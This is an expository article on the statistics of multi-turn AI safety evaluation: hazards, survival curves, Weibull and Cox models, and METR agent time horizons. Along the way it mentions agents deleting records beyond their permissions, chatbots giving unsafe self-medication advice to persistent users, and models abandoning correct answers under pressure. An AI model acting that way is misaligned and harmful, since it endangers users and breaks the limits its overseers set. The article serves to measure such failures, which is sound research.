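# Measuring how the risk of AI misbehavior rises with conversation length and turn count

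## Turns, sessions and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies use these models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. Both sometimes do things their developers have tried to prevent. A chatbot may tell a user which prescription drug to take for a serious infection, or an agent may delete records it had no permission to touch. To find out how often this happens, researchers usually send a model many separate harmful requests, read the single reply to each, and use the share of bad replies as the model's safety score.

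Most real conversations last longer than a single turn. In the customer-service chats used in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), only 24.3% ended after one user message, the median was three messages, and the 95th percentile was ten. However, Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, observe that safety evaluations often rely on a single harmful prompt, and according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the single turn is still the dominant unit of evaluation. A single-turn score doesn't show how a model will behave at its fiftieth reply, or how likely it is to fail at least once by then.

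### Turns, steps and sessions

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A step is one action by an agent, such as running a command, and a single turn can contain many steps. A session is one whole conversation or agent run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100, which works out to some forty steps per session. A failure rate is hard to interpret without its unit. If one in 100 such sessions contains a single failure, the rate is 1% per session, 0.25% per turn and 0.025% per step.

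Researchers also count turns differently. Salmani and Lewis number every message from both the user and the model, so their "depth 101" corresponds to 51 model replies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures a turn by the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Sessions can be hard to identify too. Anthropic cannot reliably group the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models, so it can analyze single actions in that traffic but cannot calculate what share of whole agent runs go wrong.

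Session lengths are very uneven. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted how often users responded to an answer in 98,007 conversations from two public collections. The median was between one and three exchanges on every platform, but Google Gemini's mean was 11.2 against a median of three, which implies a small number of very long conversations. These figures are at best a rough guide to ordinary use, because they leave out conversations in which the user never replied to an answer, and one of the collections consists of chats that people chose to share. They suggest that a three-turn test covers the typical chat but misses the long sessions, which offer the most opportunities to fail.

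Length also matters because a chatbot's earlier replies become part of its input. A language model does not remember them by itself, so at each turn the chat software sends it the conversation so far, up to the limit of its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. By the fiftieth turn, the model is responding to fifty user messages and 49 of its own replies, including any in which it has already given way, unless the software has cut or summarized older messages. These earlier messages could change the risk of misbehavior in the next reply, and such a change would be a history effect.

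### Judges

A failure is a reply or action that breaks the rule under test, as decided by a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Rules vary a good deal. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on training models to stay safe over several turns, scores each reply from −3 to 3 and places the failure at the first turn that scores below 2. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) places it at the first turn where a model abandons an answer it initially got right, a lapse of consistency that need not harm anyone.

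Automatic judges make mistakes, and may make many under attack conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. But the sample contains only replies that an earlier automatic judge had flagged as harmful. It leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result is not the error rate over a whole test. Even a good judge's mistakes add up over long sessions. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 40% of fifty-turn sessions in which nothing went wrong. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend calibrating model judges against human audits and using fixed software checks for hard rules, such as a permission that an agent must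 not exceed.

### Failure rate, hazard and cumulative failure

Suppose that a researcher runs many sessions and a judge labels every reply. Three quantities then describe the results, and studies often confuse them.

The failure rate at turn t is the share of all sessions whose reply at turn t is a failure, whatever happened earlier. The hazard at turn t, written h(t), is the probability of a first failure at turn t among sessions that have not yet failed. The cumulative failure probability is the probability of at least one failure by turn t.

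A session gets through turn t without a failure only if it has got through every turn before it. The share of sessions with no failure yet, S(t), is therefore a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The cumulative failure probability is 1 − S(t), and a plot of S(t) against turns is a survival curve. The product formula for S(t) does not require turns to be independent, because each hazard is calculated only over sessions that have not yet failed. Failure rates can replace hazards in the product only if failures at different turns are independent.

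Statisticians call a session censored if it ends, or the test stops, before any failure occurs. Li and colleagues follow conversations for at most eight rounds, so a conversation that is still correct after the eighth is censored, because its first failure may come at round nine or later, or never. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same hazard to agents, with steps in place of turns and censoring at step 20. Survival models estimate hazards from data that include censored sessions, without assuming that those sessions would never fail.

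### A worked example

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 medical scenarios, for a total of 4,000 three-turn conversations. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, says they intend to self-treat, and asks for guidance on medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in a different form. Jamil and Schmitt fixed all the user's messages beforehand, so every model received the same ones regardless of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judge and labeled a reply unsafe if it gave actionable help with the plan, for instance by recommending a drug or a dose. An intermediate label, "leaky", covered replies that disclosed relevant information but gave no actionable help. The main analysis does not count these as failures.

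The hazards in the table follow from the counts that Jamil and Schmitt give for every possible sequence of three labels.

| Turn | Unsafe replies, of 4,000 | Sessions with no earlier failure | First failures | Hazard | Cumulative failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,054 (26.4%) | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2,521 (63.0%) | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 2,122 (53.1%) | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% | 71.6% |

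The first failures add up to 2,864, or 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations, which matches the published share with at least one unsafe reply. More than half of all third replies were unsafe, but most of these came in conversations that had already failed, and only 225 conversations failed for the first time at turn three. The share of unsafe replies fell between turns two and three, partly because 495 conversations went from an unsafe reply back to a safe one, but cumulative failure cannot fall. As Jamil and Schmitt point out, a later refusal does not retract guidance that the user has already received.

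If failures at the three turns were independent, the probability of no failure would be 0.736 × 0.370 × 0.470, or about 0.128, and the cumulative failure probability would be about 87%. The true figure is almost 16 points lower because failures cluster in the same conversations. Of the conversations that were unsafe at turn one, 88.8% were unsafe at turn two, compared with 53.8% of the rest. All three replies were unsafe in 819 conversations, compared with about 350 if failures were independent.

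Some of this clustering comes from pooling eight very different models. Doing the independence calculation separately for each model and averaging the results lowers the estimate from 87% to about 82%, so differences between models account for roughly a third of the gap. The rest arises within each model. Some scenarios may be easier to get wrong at every turn, or one unsafe reply may make the next more likely, but these counts alone are not enough to tell which.

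Scoring only the first turn would have missed most of the failures. Of the 2,915 conversations with a strictly safe first reply, 1,789 (61.4%) became unsafe later. First-turn scores would also have made comparisons between some models misleading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe first reply less often than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% vs. 33.8%), but after a safe first reply, it later failed more often (96.2% vs. 70.9%).

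Two physicians labeled 400 of the conversations, and the labels from the judge, GPT-4o, matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies. GPT-4o was slightly lenient, marking a failure in 66.0% of these conversations, compared with 70.5% for the physicians. The choice of rule matters more, since counting leaky replies as failures raises the overall figure from 71.6% to 78.7%. None of these percentages estimates how often real patients receive unsafe advice, because the scenarios are synthetic and every one has a user who persists.

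Depending on how failures are counted, the same 4,000 conversations can give a rate of 53.1%, 16.5% or 71.6% at turn three, or 47.5% averaged over all 12,000 replies. Published studies also count failures differently. Salmani and Lewis continue their conversations after the first unsafe reply and report the share of safe replies at each depth, which is one minus a failure rate. Studies of hostile users tend to report a cumulative measure called the attack success rate, the share of test objectives for which the user obtained a forbidden reply within the allowed turns. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates a separate set of 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), and its judge gives each whole dialogue a single label. The result is cumulative within each length, but because the sets are separate, the figure could drop from one length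 to the next, which cannot happen when a researcher follows one set of conversations. For agents, Qi and colleagues recommend reporting rates for whole episodes alongside rates of rule violations per step, since a run can reach its goal and still break a rule on the way.

### What "risk rises with length" can mean

In the simplest sense, risk rises with length because longer sessions contain more chances to fail. Cumulative failure goes up with every turn that carries any risk, even if the model gets no worse. In TAF-MED it rose from 66.0% to 71.6% at the third turn, although the hazard (the chance of failing at a given turn after no earlier failure) had dropped sharply.

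Rising risk can also mean that the hazard itself increases, so that a model that has gone forty turns without failing is more likely to fail at the next one than it was at the start. This is a stronger claim, and a hazard averaged over many sessions is weak evidence for or against it, partly because the user's requests change from turn to turn. In TAF-MED, the share of unsafe second replies after a safe first one ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up question, so the jump in hazard at turn two may be due more to what the user asked than to the length of the conversation.

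Fragile sessions also fail early and drop out of the calculation. xAI's Grok 4.3 supplied one in eight of the TAF-MED conversations at the start but a quarter of those still without a failure at turn three, where its hazard was 3.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 41 conversations left at that turn, with a hazard of 66%. If each session had its own constant risk, this sorting would make the average hazard fall over time, and an observer might conclude that the models were becoming safer. A rising average is harder to explain by this sorting, provided that the requests stay comparable.

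Finally, sessions that go wrong may run longer even if their length did little to cause the failure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have prompted the declarations and would have stayed anyway. A correlation among 19 self-selected participants can't show which explanation is right.

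*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs, and failure here means only that the agent did not fix the bug. For every agent, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But among agents working on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Hard bugs take more steps and cause more failures, which is enough to make long runs look dangerous. A cap on session length would remove later chances to fail and interrupt any build-up of risk within a conversation, but an agent that fails because its task is hard would presumably still fail.

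## How a small risk per turn adds up, in theory

The simplest way to turn a risk per turn into a risk per session is to assume that the hazard never changes. Each turn then carries the same probability h of a first failure, and the product for S(t) becomes a power. A session gets through T turns without a failure with probability (1 − h)^T, so the cumulative failure probability is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

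At a hazard of 0.001 per turn, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after ten turns, 18% after 200 and 63% after 1,000. Multiplying the hazard by the number of turns is accurate enough for short sessions. It overshoots for longer ones, giving 20% at turn 200 and 100% at turn 1,000, because a session can have only one first failure.

The formula can also be used to find the hazard needed to meet a target. A developer who wants at most 1% of 200-turn sessions to contain a failure needs a hazard of about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 turns. A test of a few hundred prompts can't confirm a rate that low, even if it finds no failures.

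### The half-life

If the hazard h is constant, sessions have a half-life, which is the number of turns by which half of them have failed. It equals ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h), or roughly 0.693 / h. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at a hazard of 0.01, the share of runs without an error drops below one half at 69 steps. At a hazard of 0.001, this takes 693 steps. The half-life is the same from any starting point, so at a hazard of 0.001, a session that has gone 693 turns without failing still has a 50% chance of getting through the next 693.

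Stricter thresholds greatly shorten the safe length. At a hazard of 0.001, half of all sessions get through 693 turns without misbehavior, 90% get through 105, and 99% get through ten. Halving the hazard doubles these lengths. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks minor on a short benchmark, but it increases the half-life from 69 steps to 138.

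For simplicity, Sinha and colleagues assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. Assuming no correction is reasonable for many kinds of misbehavior, where a single failure is enough to cause harm, but a constant error rate is harder to defend.

### Extrapolating from early turns

Suppose that 10% of sessions have a 5% hazard at every turn and the other 90% have none, perhaps because only a tenth of users raise a subject that the model handles badly. At turn one, 0.5% of sessions fail. A researcher who takes 0.5% as the constant hazard of every session will predict 63% failure by turn 200. The true figure is about 10%, because nearly all the vulnerable sessions have failed by then and the other 90% of sessions have no risk of failing.

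The estimate improves only slowly as the test gets longer. Extrapolating from the first ten turns still gives 56%, and extrapolating from the first fifty gives 32%. Over those fifty turns, the average hazard falls from 0.5% to about 0.045%, purely because the vulnerable sessions drop out.

Extrapolating from the average hazard at turn one overstates later risk whenever each session has its own constant hazard and these hazards differ. This happens because (1 − h)^T is a convex function of h, so average survival is higher in a mixed group than in a group where every session has the average hazard. Working backward from long sessions understates early risk. A researcher who knew only that 10% of sessions fail within 200 turns would infer a constant hazard of about 0.05% per turn and expect 0.5% of sessions to fail by turn ten, when in fact 4% do.

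If the hazard rises during a session, extrapolating from early turns underestimates the later risk. For example, if the hazard is 0.0001 times the turn number, it rises from 0.01% at turn one to 2% at turn 200. Only 0.55% of sessions fail in the first ten turns. Extrapolating from those turns, assuming a constant hazard, predicts that about 10% of sessions fail by turn 200 and half by around turn 1,260. In fact, about 87% fail by turn 200, and half fail by turn 118.

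| Hazard | Failed by turn 10 | Extrapolated to turn 200 | True figure at turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% at every turn | 1.0% | 18% | 18% |
| 5% in a tenth of sessions, zero in the rest | 4.0% | 56% | 10% |
| 0.01% × turn number | 0.55% | 10% | 87% |

Researchers would struggle to tell these cases apart with a ten-turn test. With 1,000 sessions, the rising hazard would produce five or six failures in total, too few to show a trend.

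The risk per turn can rise in practice, at least for simple mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them on each turn to look up a word and add its value to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these results are weak evidence about models that reason before they reply.

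Different abilities can also decay differently within the same run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of a repetitive task separately. In longer runs, the model made more errors in recognizing items it had already seen, but its errors in applying the rules stayed roughly stable, and it made no errors in its running count. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat simple operations such as replacing letters in a string. For every model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent.

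### The Weibull model

Statisticians often allow for a changing hazard with the Weibull model, which adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ is the scale, the time by which about 63% of sessions have failed, and k is the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it stays constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The rising hazard in the last example is very nearly that of a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 141 turns.

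Extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of shape. If 1% of sessions have failed by turn 10, a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.5 gives 4% by turn 200, a shape of 1 gives 18%, and a shape of 2 gives 98%.

A Weibull survival curve always approaches zero, so it cannot describe a population in which most sessions would never fail. Its shape parameter also describes the whole group, not individual sessions. A fitted value below 1 could mean that each session becomes safer as it goes on, or only that the mix of surviving sessions has changed, as in the example where a tenth of sessions are vulnerable.

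### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-developed argument over whether the hazard rises or falls is about agents and uses data from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR gives agents software tasks that take humans from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as a function of the time humans take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

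Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard per minute of human working time was enough to explain these curves. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life. If it had a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A constant hazard also implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the difference between 0.25 and 0.32 to be within the noise.

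METR's curve has two parameters, a horizon and a slope. Ord drew one-parameter exponential curves over the results for six agents and judged by eye that they fit roughly as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord called for a formal comparison, but took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

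A later test on mathematics gives the idea moderate support. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 computational problems, using the fastest human solving times to measure problem length. Across the 22 best-covered systems, exponential decay explained a median of 92% of the variation in success (R² = 0.92). But that figure comes from binned data, which averages away much of the difference between problems.

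Human success rates did not follow the exponential. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that humans might be better at repairing earlier errors, or that the curve might combine people of different ability. In a footnote, Ord added that the agents' curves could hide a similar effect. If some tasks are harder than others per minute, the hazard across the whole set would appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

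Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull model and found a shape parameter below 1 for every agent. The strongest agents at the time had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had about 0.37, which would mean that humans who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. More capable agents had a much lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no different from those of weaker ones. Hamilton was cautious about these estimates because the model's two parameters are correlated and there is little data on the weaker agents.

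In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord was convinced because every agent had a shape parameter significantly below 1, not by the better fit alone, since a model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. If the hazard declines, agents succeed more often than a half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on tasks much shorter than it.

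However, the agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted largely the same tasks. If those tasks vary in difficulty per minute, that variation would push every agent's estimate below 1. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

### Length as difficulty

Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the same curves without any hazard. The intuition is that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask. Hilton gives each task a number n_T, proportional to its length, and each agent a number n_M for its ability. The task draws n_T random numbers, the agent draws n_M from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Its probability of success is then:

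n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests such as chess games, where the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' scores. It is also METR's curve with the slope fixed at 1. Hilton checked the slopes that METR's code produces and found values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. The slope for humans was 0.56. Errors in the human times would flatten the slopes, which could explain why most fell a little short of 1. A slope of 1 also implies that the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which is very close to the ratio METR estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

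Hilton thought neither account was complete. The constant-hazard model leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the contest model leaves out the chance of failing on a subtask that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face the subtasks one by one, each with its own probability of success. He described the constant-hazard model as a null hypothesis that would eventually be beaten.

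The table gives the success rates under each account, with task length relative to the agent's 50% horizon. The Weibull column uses a shape parameter of 0.6, which is about where Ord found the agents clustered.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Hilton's contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93.3% | 84.0% | 90.9% |
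| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.1% |

All three curves pass through the same midpoint, so they differ mainly at the ends, where the data are poor. Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's two-parameter curve and found that each fitted better for seven agents. In a March research note, METR (2026) predicted the results on each family of similar tasks from the results on the others. The Weibull and most versions of METR's curve did about equally well, and the best predictions came from giving every agent the same slope. The choice of curve still matters a great deal for very reliable performance. According to Ord, the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't show which is right.

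### One curve, several explanations

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the claim in Ord's footnote. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less. Hilton's curve is a simple case, which results exactly when the hazards per minute are exponentially distributed across tasks. Zhao also showed that hazards that rise within every task can generate the same curve, given enough variation between tasks. A fitted shape below 1 therefore cannot establish that agents become safer or more reliable as a task goes on.

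Running the same task repeatedly can help test whether its hazard is constant. Suppose a task takes t minutes and has a constant hazard r per minute. An agent finishes it in one run with probability e^(−rt), and in both of two runs with probability e^(−2rt), which is also its chance of finishing a task twice as long with the same hazard. If hazards are constant within tasks, the success rate for both of two runs should therefore match the single-run rate at twice the task length, however much r varies between tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the matching single-run length would be more than double, and if it rises, less than double.

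Zhao applied this to METR's public records. For the five strongest agents in the first release, the gap was a factor of about 1.2 to 1.35, and all the 95% intervals excluded a factor of two, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks. No agent in either release showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

Repeated runs often agree, which helps show why. Zhao cites a calculation from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. An agent tends either to be able to do a task or not, so much of the apparent decline in hazard may come from sorting tasks into these two groups.

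Zhao's result depends on how METR measured task length. In the second release, nine of the ten strongest agents had intervals below a factor of two, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that humans had been timed on. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. If longer tasks are harder for agents than we would expect from their human times, the same pattern would appear without any agent getting worse during a run. The evidence for a falling hazard is now considerably weaker, but the evidence for a rising hazard still depends on these assumptions.

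### What carries over to misbehavior

All of this work is about failing to complete tasks. METR scores only the result, so an agent can pass even if it broke a rule on the way. The task-success curves and half-lives in METR's data therefore don't estimate how long an agent will go without misbehaving.

The measure of length doesn't transfer either. METR (2026) explained in a January note that a time horizon is the amount of human labor an agent can replace, and that agents usually work much faster than humans. Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. The average share of a software task that agents completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks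 to 0.44 on the longest, but for document-processing tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A chatbot conversation may have no human working time, and none of METR's tasks includes a person who replies to the agent over several turns.

Researchers who study misbehavior can measure the average hazard directly by counting first failures at each turn, as in the TAF-MED example, whereas METR's analysts infer a hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths. Counting first failures still can't separate changes in the hazard within a session from differences between sessions, and Zhao's use of repeated runs is worth borrowing for that purpose.

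In the example with a vulnerable tenth, suppose the risk depends on the scenario and a researcher runs each scenario twice for ten turns. About 4% of runs would fail. Both runs would fail in 1.6% of scenarios, ten times the 0.16% expected if every scenario carried the same risk. The excess would show the researcher that much of the risk was concentrated in particular scenarios, and that extrapolating the early average to turn 200 would overstate the risk.

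Rarity is the hardest problem to avoid. Debates about agents concern success rates between roughly 20% and 80%, whereas a developer may care about a failure that happens once in thousands of turns. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. Hamilton estimated that telling the competing curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. At a true hazard of 0.001, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would report about ten false failures for every real one.

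## Estimating risk turn by turn from test conversations

A forecast for a long session depends on how the hazard changes from turn to turn. Researchers can estimate this from test conversations with survival analysis, statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, a conversation corresponds to a patient, a turn to a month, and the first failure to death.

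The main advantage of survival analysis is how it treats conversations that never fail. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged six chatbots with eight follow-up messages after each correct answer, and reported the average round at which a chatbot first switched to a wrong answer. For conversations with no switch, the paper's formula sets this round at nine, one past the end of the test, but the accompanying text sets it at −1. A chatbot that switches in the first round of half its conversations and never in the other half would average five under the formula and zero under the text. Survival analysis treats the conversations without a switch as censored, so each one counts as eight rounds without a switch.

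### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Suppose a researcher collects 100 conversations with a chatbot, each at most five turns long. The chatbot breaks the rule being tested in 18 of them. In another 64, the user leaves before turn five without any failure, and the remaining 18 last all five turns without a failure.

| Turn | Still under observation | First failures | Hazard | No failure yet, S(t) | Ended after this turn without failing |
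|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 95.0% | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 90.3% | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 85.7% | 17 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 77.2% | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 69.4% | 18 |

The hazard and S(t) are calculated as in the TAF-MED example, except that conversations the user has left also drop out of the count. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958. Here it gives a cumulative failure probability of 30.6% by turn five.

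Simply dividing the 18 failures by all 100 conversations gives 18%, which is too low because it assumes the chatbot would never have failed with the users who left, had they stayed. Counting only the 36 conversations that failed or reached the end gives 50%, which is too high because it ignores the 64 that went well until the user left.

The last rows of such a table matter most for long sessions, but they are also the least certain. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the margin of error of a Kaplan–Meier curve, gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 44% for the cumulative failure probability. More than half of the variance comes from turn five, where only 20 conversations are left.

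The estimator also assumes that users who left early would have faced the same later risk as users who stayed. If people with harmless questions left satisfied while people who wanted something forbidden kept trying, the estimate would be too high for users as a whole. Without the assumption, the data show only that the five-turn figure is between 18% and 82%. Laboratory tests usually avoid this problem because a script sends every message and all the conversations have the same maximum length.

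### Three kinds of regression

A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a group as a whole. To find out whether the hazard depends on the topic, the user's tone or the chatbot's developer, researchers fit a regression with these variables as covariates.

Discrete-time hazard regression splits every conversation into one row for each turn under observation. The 100 conversations above would become 300 rows, 18 of them marked as failures. A logistic regression then estimates the hazard h in each row:

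log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + βx

Here α_t is a separate baseline for each turn, so the hazard can vary in any pattern from turn to turn. The covariate is x, and e^β is its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a hazard of 5% to 9.5%, since doubling the odds nearly doubles the hazard when the hazard is low. The basic version assumes the same odds ratio at every turn, but a researcher can relax this by giving the covariate a different β at early and late turns.

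The Cox model, which is very common in medicine, works on the hazard directly:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

The Cox model lets the baseline hazard h₀(t) take any shape, so it makes no assumption about whether the hazard rises with each turn. Each time a conversation fails, the model compares it with all the others still under observation at that turn, and the baseline cancels out. The model does assume proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio e^β is the same at every turn. A covariate that doubles the hazard at turn one also doubles it at turn eight. The model was designed for continuous time, in which two failures rarely coincide. In an eight-turn test, hundreds of conversations can fail at the same turn, so discrete-time regression is often the more natural choice.

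Accelerated failure time models describe the time to failure, T, instead of the hazard:

log T = μ + βx + σε

A covariate in this model lengthens or shortens the time to failure. If e^β is 2, it takes twice as many turns for any given share of conversations to fail. The researcher has to choose a distribution for the random term ε, which determines the shapes the hazard can take. A Weibull hazard can only rise, only fall or stay constant, whereas a log-normal hazard typically rises and then falls. Estimates beyond the last observed turn depend heavily on this choice. Conformal lower bounds on the time to failure avoid this weakness because they don't assume a shape.

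The Weibull model is both an accelerated failure time model and a proportional hazards model. With a shape parameter of 2, for example, a covariate that doubles the time to failure also cuts the hazard to a quarter at every turn, so the hazards are proportional.

### Covariates that change during a conversation

Some covariates change during a conversation, such as the amount of text so far or the number of subjects the user has raised. *Time varying survival regression*, a page in the documentation of the Python library lifelines, uses heart transplants to show the danger of treating such covariates as fixed. If patients must wait at least a year for a transplant, everyone who dies in the first year counts as a patient without one. A simple comparison would then make going without a transplant look more dangerous than it is, because patients had to survive the wait to receive one.

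Conversations can produce the same artefact. Suppose the hazard is 20% at every turn, and each user message adds 0.5 to a running total of topic drift, which has no effect on risk. A conversation that fails at turn two ends with a total of 1.0, and one that fails at turn six ends with 3.0. Anyone comparing final totals would wrongly conclude that drift makes conversations last longer.

Analysts can fix this by recording the covariate's value at each turn and comparing only conversations that have reached the same turn. In this example, every conversation has a total of 1.0 at turn two, so the false association disappears.

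### What the three studies count as a failure

Three studies have applied these methods to language models, but none measures safety failures in a growing conversation. Li and colleagues, in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, record a lapse of consistency, the first wrong answer a chatbot gives under pressure. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, records a safety failure, useful help with a harmful request, but measures time as repeated attempts at the same request. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* records the step at which an agent takes a small reward when waiting would earn a larger one, a poor decision that the rules allow at any step.

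### Wrong answers under pressure

Li and colleagues analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models. The conversations come from the *Firm or Fickle?* benchmark, which has 700 multiple-choice questions in 39 subjects. If the model's first answer is correct, the user challenges it in up to eight messages, for example by expressing doubt, claiming expertise or proposing a wrong alternative.

They fitted Cox models, accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, and tested the predictions on held-out conversations. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which a model correctly predicts which conversation fails first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

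| Statistical model | C-index | Brier score, all rounds | Brier, round 4 | Brier, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, basic | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.446 |
| Cox, with separate drift effects per chatbot | 0.868 | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.445 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal accelerated failure time | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.262 | 0.084 |

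Li and colleagues conclude that accelerated failure time models are clearly better. These models' advantage in ranking conversations is tiny, so the conclusion depends on the Brier scores, which look odd. At round four, every model in the table does worse than a constant guess of 50%. At round eight, the log-normal model's Brier score of 0.000 would require almost perfect predictions for every conversation, while the Cox models do much worse than the constant guess.

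The basic Cox model's scores also rise steadily from 0.123 at round one to 0.446 at round seven and then stay there. A model that predicted every conversation would almost certainly survive would produce a curve like this, because its score at each round would equal the share of conversations that had failed by then. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but if it did, the Cox models' poor scores reflect a mistake in calculating probabilities.

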